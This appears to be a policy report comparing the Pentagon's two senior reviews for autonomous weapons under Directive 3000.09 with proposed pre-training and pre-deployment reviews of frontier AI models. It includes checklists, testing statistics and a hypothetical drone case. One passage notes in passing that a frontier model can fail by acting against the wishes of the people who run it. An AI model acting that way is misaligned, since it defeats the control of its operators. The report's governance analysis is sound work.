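# Reviewing frontier AI before training and before deployment, compared with the Pentagon's two approvals for autonomous weapons

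## The two weapons approvals and the AI milestones they are compared with

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It mainly covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued the directive in November 2012. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive, called the 2012 version the world's first policy on such weapons (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The rewritten version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described it as current policy in March 2026.

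Under the directive, three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, when the department commits to building a particular weapon. Three top officials must approve the weapon again before it is fielded, or made available for operational use. This procedure is called senior review.

People who work on AI policy have proposed checking frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, at two points that look similar to those of the Pentagon's approvals. In a pre-training review, outside reviewers would check a planned large training run, the computation that produces a model, before it starts. In a pre-deployment review, outside reviewers would check the trained model before people outside the developer can use it.

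### What the directive is for, and why it requires two approvals

The stated purpose is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or one that causes unacceptable collateral damage. In 2003, for instance, Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error, as Breaking Defense recalled in a report on the new text. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The aim is an acceptable level of risk in a weapon that still does its job, and the glossary expressly rules out interpreting this as zero risk.

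The directive does not ban any class of weapon. According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon believed it did, and he thought this belief was holding back programmes that the policy allows. Some autonomous weapons don't need senior review. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which has protected ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980, is exempt because it is purely defensive, even though it has an automatic mode for when there are too many threats for a person to track. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. A frontier model therefore falls outside the directive unless someone builds it into a weapon, regardless of what the model could do to a computer network.

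The directive contains no explicit reason for requiring approval twice, but the two checklists make it fairly plain. Officials examine a design and its test plans before development, then examine what the tests have demonstrated before fielding. They cannot tell from a paper design whether the finished weapon will work against an enemy who is trying to fool it. If they reviewed the weapon only at the end, the department would already have signed contracts and spent most of the development money, so changing the basic targeting logic would be expensive. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, judged in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the essence of the process was largely unchanged.

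### The stages of a weapons programme

A new weapon usually begins with laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. This science and technology work does not need senior review. Horowitz stressed at a January 2023 briefing, reported by Breaking Defense, that the directive does not cover it. Even the most advanced autonomous projects of the time, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter uncrewed ship, were still experimental.

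From there, a large programme follows a fixed sequence set out in the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020). Officials first confirm a military need and compare ways of meeting it. Next, during technology maturation, several competing firms normally demonstrate the new technologies in realistic surroundings. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* explains that engineers usually also build prototypes of parts of the weapon at this stage and work towards a preliminary design of the whole. That design normally undergoes a technical examination, called the preliminary design review, before the programme can go further, although the official in charge of the programme's milestones can postpone the review.

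Milestone B is the department's main commitment to a programme. It commits the department to "a specific product, budget profile, choice of suppliers, contract term, schedule", as the Defense Acquisition University's *Milestone B* puts it, and to the events leading to production. The programme must first show that it has dealt adequately with its risks, including technology, engineering and cost risks. Major programmes start formal development at this milestone. A programme is broadly "major" if it is expected to cost more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. Smaller programmes start formal development after the preliminary design review. In both cases, the officials who conduct the senior review before development can normally expect a preliminary design and some prototype results.

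After Milestone B, contractors complete the detailed design, build the weapon and test it. A further decision, Milestone C, authorizes limited production, and the weapon then undergoes operational testing under realistic conditions before full production. The senior review before fielding must take place before operational use, but it isn't tied to any of these milestones. The Department of Defense expressly distinguishes operational use from testing, exercises and experiments, so the armed forces can fire an autonomous weapon on test ranges for years without that approval.

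### The stages of a frontier model

An AI developer also starts small, training many little models to compare data sets, network designs and training settings. Its researchers extrapolate from the results to guess how a much larger model would perform. These experiments yield a recipe for the large pre-training run and a budget of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the run will use.

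In pre-training, a language model learns from an enormous body of text and computer code, usually by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Some post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. This can add new skills as well as change how the model responds. Developers test the model throughout, most intensively towards the end. Capability evaluations measure what it can do, especially in dangerous areas such as hacking or biology, and other tests check whether its safeguards hold.

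The developer's own staff are often the first to use the model for real work. Selected customers or outside testers may then get access in a limited preview. For general release, the developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, so that it can still change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, which lets anyone with suitable hardware copy the model and run it indefinitely.

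The stages of AI development don't follow a strict order. A developer can post-train a single pre-trained model many times and release several products from it, and a model can go back for more training after months of use. AI projects also don't have to stop between stages until someone signs an approval, as weapons projects do at Milestone B.

### Licences for development and for deployment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the two-point scheme. The white paper drew on researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. Among other options, it considered requiring one government licence to develop a frontier model and another to deploy it widely. The deployment licence, the more conventional of the two, would depend on the developer meeting a set of safety standards, much as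 a drug company must properly test a medicine before selling it.

Why add a licence for development? Their first argument was that thieves can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before release. A check at release does nothing about a copy that has already gone. What happened to LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023, shows how quickly this can go wrong. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. (Strictly this was a leak from a limited release, so tighter rules on sharing would have helped as much as a check on training.)

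They also pointed out that models are used before wide release. Crowdworkers test a model and the developer's employees use it internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be released generally, because the developer wants them to produce intellectual property that it then sells in another form. A licence that applied only to wide deployment would not cover such models.

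In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They cited two US precedents for approval at the development stage: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and a federal programme registers holders of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Both cover things that can do harm while still officially under research. The Pentagon's concern is somewhat different, because its approval before development covers a weapon that mostly does not exist yet.

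### Setting the two sequences side by side

| Weapons programme | Frontier model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology work | Small experiments | Well: both are exploratory, and both come before the early review |
| Technology maturation and preliminary design review | Recipe, compute budget and forecast for the large run | Partly: a preliminary design describes functions, a recipe describes a process |
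| Senior review, then Milestone B | Pre-training review, then the large run | Well in timing, poorly in evidence |
| Detailed design, building and testing | Pre-training, post-training and testing | Partly: training creates abilities that nobody designed one by one |
| Limited production and operational testing | Internal use and limited preview | Poorly: a weapon on trial is not yet in service, while a model in internal use already does real work |
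| Senior review, then fielding | Pre-deployment review, then general release or publication of weights | Partly: the armed forces keep control of a fielded weapon, and nobody controls published weights |

The comparison fits best at the point of commitment, which is Milestone B for weapons and the start of a large training run for AI. Both come after cheap exploration and before the main expense, so a reviewer can still get changes made at a tolerable cost. Leaving the exploration unreviewed also makes sense in both fields, since most experiments lead nowhere.

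Ships and spacecraft cost so much apiece that some programmes build no prototype purely for testing. The Department of Defense lets such a programme test the first one built and then put it into service, and combine Milestone B with the later decision on production. A large training run is rather like this, because its output is the product, or at least the raw material for it, and there is no cheaper full-size version to try first. But copying a model costs almost nothing, while a second ship costs about as much as the first, so AI has no real counterpart to the slow build-up of production that gives the Pentagon time for operational testing.

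The second approvals match less well than the first because they come at different points. A pre-deployment review, as people usually define it, comes just before outsiders get access to a model. If AI policy adopted the directive's definition of fielding word for word, a developer would need the second approval earlier, before its own engineers relied on the model for their daily work, because that is operational use rather than a test.

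Development speed is another difference, and probably a large one in practice. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in its 2026 weapons assessment that the average major weapons programme now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability. AI moves much faster. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had probably developed Gopher, which did better on a wide range of benchmarks, by that December, according to Anderljung and colleagues. A three-month review would take up about 2% of a 12-year schedule, but nearly half of a seven-month lead.

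The two kinds of review also guard against somewhat different dangers. The weapons reviews guard against unintended engagements, in which a weapon does something its own commanders did not want. A frontier model can fail in much the same way, by acting against the wishes of the people who run it, but much of the concern about frontier models is misuse. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, it has done what its user asked, and making it more reliable would not prevent the harm.

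The two early reviews differ most, though, in how much reviewers have to examine. By the time a weapon reaches senior review, it has a preliminary design and a stated mission that specifies targets, environment and limits on time and area, so officials can ask whether the design suits the mission. Before a model's training run, reviewers have a training recipe, a budget and a forecast. The model has no single mission, and its developer finds out what it can do by training it and then testing it. Testing can still miss capabilities. Users discovered after release that language models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test for every task at which such a model might excel.

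This is a difference of degree. Weapons also surprise their makers, which is why the Department of Defense requires testing to include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Developers can partly forecast an AI model's performance, since its overall error rate has tended to fall smoothly as they add compute and data, but particular skills are harder to predict. Anderljung and colleagues cited sudden gains in modular arithmetic and in answering questions in Persian, while noting that researchers disagree about how real such jumps are.

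The development licence they sketched suits this shortage of evidence quite well, because a regulator could inspect nearly all of its suggested conditions without knowing what the model will be able to do. Those conditions were security against theft, registers of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

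## What the Pentagon verifies before development and before fielding

The Pentagon's approval before development is more demanding than the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues sketched. Three officials must verify seven things about the weapon, most of which are features of its design. Before fielding, three officials must verify seven more, mostly from tests and demonstrations.

Both lists come from the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September 2026, so parts of the procedure may already have changed. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rushed rewrite could weaken the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan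 to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Which weapons need senior review

A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets as well as engaging them. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses an individual target or a "specific target group" before it fires, and the weapon may then do the rest, such as tracking the target and homing in on it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that these definitions depend on the operator's role in targeting and have little to do with how sophisticated the technology is.

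The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be quite fine. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a column of tanks that a scout has just reported, but autonomous if the operator sends it to find and destroy any tank of a given model in a valley.

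Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if they rely on crew procedures to maximize the likelihood that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator chose. Their classification depends partly on how crews behave, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the missile alone. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, as does a weapon with a supervisor who can stop it.

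The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, systems that are not weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire. It does cover non-lethal weapons and weapons that apply no physical force, such as jammers.

Other weapons must follow the directive's rules on design and testing but can skip senior review, because of how the armed forces intend to use them. There are four exempt uses:

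- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people in them, when an attack comes too fast or in too great numbers, provided that the weapons target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

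The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new; the Department of Defense's 2012 text had only the other three. It is also looser than the exemption for bases and crewed platforms, because it isn't limited to local defence or to sudden and massed attacks.

Because exemptions depend on intended use, the same hardware can be exempt in one role and not in another. The Phalanx gun needs no senior review while it defends a ship, but the Navy would need approval to send it ashore to hunt for vehicles on its own. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to make programmes document any exemption they rely on, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need approval if they later want to use the weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

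A one-page flow chart, added in 2023, puts in order the questions that determine whether a weapon needs senior review. The first is whether a previous senior review already covers the weapon, or whether the armed forces intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Three more questions cover the remaining exemptions. A single "yes" returns the weapon to the ordinary acquisition process, while four "no" answers send it to the three officials for review. If they refuse approval, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

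This scheme works best for physical systems such as aircraft, ships and munitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that people still read the definition as referring to the drone or the munition. Its wording would also fit software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones, and they wanted the updated directive to cover such software explicitly. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also called for an update, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

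Software that only suggests targets is further from being covered by the directive, because a human still selects the target, even if quickly or uncritically. Members of the House Armed Services Committee wanted to change this, and their version of the 2027 defence bill included an order to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

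The gap matters for frontier models because the armed forces already use them for planning and analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports no public evidence, as of April 2026, that the Pentagon had put a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. But Anthropic said that the department and other security agencies were using its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The 2023 text doesn't require senior review for any of that work.

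### Who signs

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, sign both approvals. Before development, the third signer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before fielding, it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who is responsible for buying weapons and keeping them in service. The directive requires all three officials to approve at each stage, so any one of them can stop a weapon.

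The 2012 directive required the same three officials to sign both approvals: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Congress later split the acquisition, technology and logistics post in two, and the Department of Defense cited changes in its organization as one reason for the 2023 update. The update also moved the military signature from the Chairman to the Vice Chairman.

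As a side effect of the split, the under secretary who accepted the test plan does not judge the results. This could be an advantage, since a newcomer has less reason to defend the original decision, but it could also mean that nobody remembers what worried the first reviewers. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created to support the senior officials, should help with continuity because both under secretaries have representatives on it throughout.

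The other members come from the Policy office, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including its lawyers. The group advises but cannot approve anything. Programme staff can also consult it before they submit a request, to find out whether their weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the group and the flow chart had turned an "amorphous" process into one that people could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the changes were meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, though they might sound like more regulation.

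Everyone in the working group must be a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces, so the reviewers are outside the programme but inside the department seeking the weapon. Most proposals for reviewing frontier models are stricter about independence, since the reviewer would come from outside the developer.

### The fourteen checks

The directive lists seven checks for each approval. Five subjects appear on both lists, and each list has two subjects of its own. The table pairs the checks by subject and shortens their wording.

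| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this, and allow careful and lawful use |
| Limits on time, area and conditions | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend; otherwise the weapon stops or gets new operator input | No separate check |
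| Risks to non-targets | The design and the concept for using the weapon account for these risks | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences, including through protection against tampering and cyberattack | The protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans are in place to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions | Tests assess these under realistic conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
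| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plans are in place to ensure consistency with the department's AI Ethical Principles | Deployment and use will be consistent with the principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
| Training and doctrine | No separate check | Both are adequate, and operators and commanders use them to understand what the weapon can and can't do |
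| Controls and displays | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the weapon's status, and switch functions on and off |

The 2012 version had five checks before development and six before fielding. The 2023 rewrite added the check on risks to non-targets, the mention of geographical limits, the monitoring regime, the proof of rapid reprogramming and both checks on AI principles.

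Human judgement is the vaguest subject in the table. According to the Congressional Research Service, a human must assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without a person approving each shot. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Service, the US government defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and kinds of warfare.

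The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) pointed out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. It also described the Senate Armed Services Committee's more detailed draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. An official could check a design for each of these. Under the 2023 text, the three officials must decide for themselves what is appropriate for each weapon, and different officials could presumably reach different answers about the same design.

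The two "no separate check" entries in the fielding column are probably small gaps. The directive's general policy already requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon keeps to its limits on time and area. Risks to non-targets should come up again in the full legal review, which must address the law of war. Still, no item on the fielding list directly requires an official to check whether the weapon stays inside its area.

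### How the evidence changes between the reviews

A programme can satisfy the check on testing with plans before development, but it needs results before fielding. To check human judgement, the early reviewers look for features in the design, and the later ones need to see that real operators can use them. Lawyers give a preliminary opinion while the weapon exists mainly as drawings, then review the actual weapon before fielding.

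Between the two approvals, the Department of Defense requires several kinds of testing. Verification tests whether the hardware and software meet their specifications, and validation tests whether they suit their purpose. Developmental testing helps engineers find and correct faults. Operational testing puts the weapon into realistic conditions, including opponents who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon also goes through repeated cyber tests, and testers must show that any AI in it is as robust as its design requires.

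The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether this work was rigorous enough, at least for the programmes the office oversees. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Senior officials cannot rerun the tests themselves, so a cut of that size could well make the approval before fielding less reliable, even if the directive stays the same.

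Some fielding checks are weaker than they first appear. The tests must "assess" performance and reliability, but the directive sets no pass mark. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but gives no numbers for them. The check on AI principles is weaker still because, even just before fielding, officials verify only that the use of AI "will be consistent" with the principles, which is partly a prediction about how people will behave.

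Under these five principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliability would be the difficult one for a frontier model, because it requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. A general-purpose model could meet this requirement if engineers gave it one narrow function inside a weapon, but hardly if soldiers were free to use it for whatever they liked.

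Most of the checks made only before fielding require a finished weapon. Officials can't tell from a design whether a tired soldier will understand a warning on a screen, or whether a training course works. Monitoring must detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and the way people use it, since any of these changes could cause failures that did not occur in testing.

Proof of rapid reprogramming covers faults that escape the tests. The programme must already have shown that engineers can change the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that turns up later. The directive does not define "fast enough". An AI developer that keeps a model on its own servers could give a similar demonstration by finding a fault, retraining the model and replacing it for every user. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot replace every user's copy.

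The early checks are harder to transfer to AI. Four of the seven concern the design: human judgement, limits, risks to non-targets, and safety and security. An engineer can point to the part of a weapon's targeting logic that makes the weapon stop at the edge of its area, but a training recipe rarely contains anything so specific. Security is a partial exception, since a reviewer can inspect the protections around a data centre before a training run begins. The other three checks transfer fairly easily, because a reviewer could examine a developer's test plans, its plans for keeping to stated principles, and a preliminary legal opinion before training starts.

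### How much risk is acceptable

The word "minimize" recurs throughout the directive, usually applied to the probability and consequences of failures. Taken literally, this standard would be impossible to meet, because engineers could always reduce the risk of unintended engagements a little further by making the weapon less likely to fire, until it never fired at all.

The 2023 glossary requires only "acceptable levels" of risk in a weapon that can still carry out its mission. The Department of Defense's 2012 version had no such sentence, so someone who wanted to block a weapon could have argued that its designers hadn't made the risk as low as possible. Under the 2023 version, that argument fails if the remaining risk is acceptable and reducing it further would stop the weapon from doing its job.

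Suppose a weapon uses image recognition and attacks only when its software is sufficiently confident that it has found a target. If engineers raise the required confidence, the weapon will usually hit fewer wrong objects but miss more real targets. Engineers can measure both kinds of error at each setting, but they can't work out from those measurements how many missed targets to accept to avoid one mistaken strike. This is probably a good reason to involve such senior officials.

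The standard for testing must also be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of unauthorized interference with the weapon. A failure rate that officials would tolerate for a weapon used far out at sea might be unacceptable for one used near a town.

The directive also does not discuss how many tests it takes to establish a low failure rate. Suppose a weapon goes through *n* independent test engagements without a mistaken strike. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Sixty clean trials therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 5%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% takes about 300, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

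Few programmes could afford thousands of live trials, particularly if each one destroys a munition, so evidence of very low failure rates has to come largely from simulation. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

### A hypothetical weapon in both reviews

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that hunts mobile air-defence launchers. (The drone and all the figures about it are invented.) A soldier draws a box on a map, sets a time limit of 30 minutes and launches the drone. It searches the box with a camera and an image-recognition network trained on pictures of one model of launcher. When it finds a launcher, it dives and explodes without further approval.

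The soldier has specified a model of launcher rather than particular launchers, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. It needs senior review because no earlier approval covers it and its use isn't exempt, since it carries explosives and isn't defending anything. The programme is too small to count as major, so formal development will begin after the preliminary design review.

The directive sets out what officials must verify but does not list the documents to submit. A sensible package for the first review would probably contain:

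- the preliminary design, including the rules by which the drone selects a target and stops searching;
- a concept of employment, which describes who may launch the drone, where, and after what checks for civilians;
- an analysis of possible failures, such as jamming, tampering and mistaken identity;
- a test plan with decoys, bad weather and civilian vehicles that look like launchers;
- a plan for following the AI principles;
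- a preliminary legal review.

The officials find a problem with how the drone navigates. It works out its position from satellite signals, and if an enemy jams them, it keeps searching from its last estimate until the 30 minutes are up. A strong wind could carry it over a town that the soldier had deliberately left outside the box. The officials can refuse approval on this ground, because the design must keep the drone within its intended area or, failing that, make it end the engagement or get new operator input. The Army could add a second navigation method and a rule that the drone ends the engagement when it can no longer establish where it is. At this stage, the Army would make these changes in drawings and software, before anyone has built the final drone.

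The officials could find this fault on paper because it lies in a rule that somebody wrote. They have much less evidence about the recognition network. An early prototype may have done well on a set of photographs, but engineers have not yet trained the final network, and nobody knows what it will confuse with a launcher. The officials can only make sure that the test plan would expose likely confusions. The reviewer of a planned training run would have the same problem with nearly everything the model might do.

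Three years later the Army asks for approval to field the drone. Its package now includes reports on developmental tests, operational tests, cyber tests and trials with ordinary soldiers, along with the training course, a monitoring plan and a full legal review. The navigation fix works, but the tests revealed a new fault. In 4 of the first 50 trials, the drone attacked a crane lorry parked under trees. Engineers retrained the network on more pictures of lorries, and the drone did not repeat the mistake in 60 further trials.

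Sixty trials without an error put the error rate below about 5% in conditions like those of the tests. Whether this is acceptable depends on where the Army plans to use the drone. In empty desert there may be almost no lorries to hit. On a road with civilian traffic, a 5% chance of attacking a lorry would be very hard to justify, and officials would want either far more evidence or a much narrower concept of employment.

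Even if the Army planned to use the drone only in the desert and the officials accepted the risk, they could still refuse approval. The directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Retraining the network and testing it again took five months, which is too slow for a fault that could kill civilians. If soldiers discovered another confusion during a war, they would have to stop using the drone for that long or go on using it with a known fault.

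The Army could build an automated test system, correct a deliberately planted fault within, say, two weeks, and apply again. Meanwhile, it could keep using the drone in tests and exercises but could not send it into combat unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review for urgent military need.

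## How the weapons approvals have worked in practice

No weapon went through the two reviews during the directive's first six years. In March 2019, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Officials have disclosed much less since then, so there is very little evidence for judging the procedure by its results.

### What is publicly known about past reviews

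The Congressional Research Service reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion in 2019. It wrote that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cited both statements in their 2023 critique of the directive.

Several things could explain why the review procedure appeared to go unused for six years. Much of the explanation is probably that the definitions and exemptions left out so many weapons. If Horowitz is right that many people in the Pentagon thought the directive banned autonomous weapons, they had no reason to ask for approval, and some weapons may never have been proposed. The spokesperson may also have left secret programmes out of the count.

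At a Pentagon briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, someone asked whether any weapon had undergone review yet. An unnamed official declined to comment on individual weapons but said staff were "constantly having conversations" about which weapons should be reviewed. Staff were therefore at least screening weapons.

In November 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, according to *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). The question had become more pressing because the Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Bajak found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the country would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.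 As of March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The official's refusal to answer in 2023 is weak evidence that a weapon had entered review by then. If none had, the official could have said "none" again without discussing any individual weapon. But officials often decline such questions out of habit, and repeating "none" would have made a later refusal more revealing.

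### Waivers and reports to Congress

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 directive, the three officials responsible for the review could request a waiver of everything except the legal review. The 2023 text kept the waiver, which Human Rights Watch counts among the directive's loopholes.

A waiver for urgent needs is reasonable in principle. If an enemy starts using a new kind of drone, troops may need a countermeasure within weeks, and a weapon with some undetected faults could be safer for them than no weapon at all. But urgent needs are common in wartime, and a rushed weapon is more likely to have faults that a review would catch. How well the waiver works depends on how often the Deputy Secretary grants it, which the public does not know.

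Congress has responded with three reporting duties, which the Congressional Research Service describes:

- Under section 251 of the 2024 defence act, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and explain the reasons for it.
- Under section 1066 of the 2025 act, the Secretary must send the committees a comprehensive report each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
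- Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

Members of those committees should therefore know much more than the public does. But a report on "approval and deployment" need not cover weapons that the three officials refused, or that a programme redesigned because of their questions, so members may not see what would be the best evidence that the reviews have an effect.

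### Criticism of the directive

Human Rights Watch's broadest objection is that the directive permits any autonomous weapon that passes review. The group wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. More than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross favour a treaty that combines prohibitions with restrictions. The US government opposes a ban and argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. This may well be true of a good weapon, but it is much harder to tell whether the reviews would stop a bad one, because no decisions have been published.

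The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to police and border agencies. It allows exports of autonomous weapons under existing rules, although the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

Other complaints concern wording changed in 2023. The 2012 text required procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times. Human Rights Watch considers the new wording weaker, and read literally, it is. The change may make little difference in practice, because no feasible number of tests can guarantee that a weapon won't fail.

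"Shall" also became "will" throughout. A Pentagon official said this followed the department's style guide, which tells staff not to use "shall". That is probably correct, and it is easy to check.

The change to the definition of an unintended engagement is more serious. The 2012 version referred to force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the new one refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that the policy would no longer cover a strike that hit its intended target but also damaged something nearby that civilians depended on. The official replied that the department meant to broaden the definition. The full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers much of the objection, although what counts as unacceptable is a matter of judgment.

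It is unclear whether the 2023 rewrite made approval easier to get. Klare saw it as a green light for new weapons, while officials saw it as clarifying a sound policy that their own staff had misunderstood. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. People who once thought the policy banned their weapon may now propose it, and they have clearer guidance on how to apply. But officials have more to verify than they did under the 2012 text, so applying could have become easier even if approval became harder to get. Only the rate of approvals and refusals could settle the matter, and the department has not disclosed it in any of the statements above.

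The disagreement over definitions that Tan described also affects any count of reviews. If a department classes a borderline missile as semi-autonomous, it need not review the missile, which then doesn't appear in the figures. Klare also asked who decides when a weapon needs review. The working group can advise on this, but programme staff who are sure their weapon is exempt have little reason to ask.

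### The Coons-Reed bill

On June 8, 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would change both reviews considerably and write them into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting its own policy.

| Feature | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Autonomous weapons, apart from exempt uses | Autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability", with exceptions |
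| Timing of the early review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves early on | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Who approves fielding | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, in consultation with the Vice Chairman |
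| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its intended use changes substantially | Three years |
| Urgent cases | The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review | The under secretary can waive the updated legal review |

Having one under secretary make both decisions is probably the largest departure from the directive. This would provide continuity, since the person who read the test plan would also see how the weapon turned out. It would also remove the Policy office's veto and leave both decisions to an official whose main job is to promote new technology. The Vice Chairman would have to be consulted before fielding but could not block it.

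The early review would cover six of the directive's seven subjects, leaving out the AI principles. The bill has five general requirements that closely resemble those principles, but it requires deliberate steps "to ensure accuracy" where the department promises deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. Before fielding, the approver would have to verify four things: human judgement, safety and security, an updated legal review and a monitoring regime.

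The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would take over most of the remaining checks, such as those for rapid reprogramming and understandable controls. The Director would have to ensure that every covered system passes them, including systems the office does not normally oversee. This division of labour would be sensible if the office had enough staff, but the proposed budget cut makes that doubtful.

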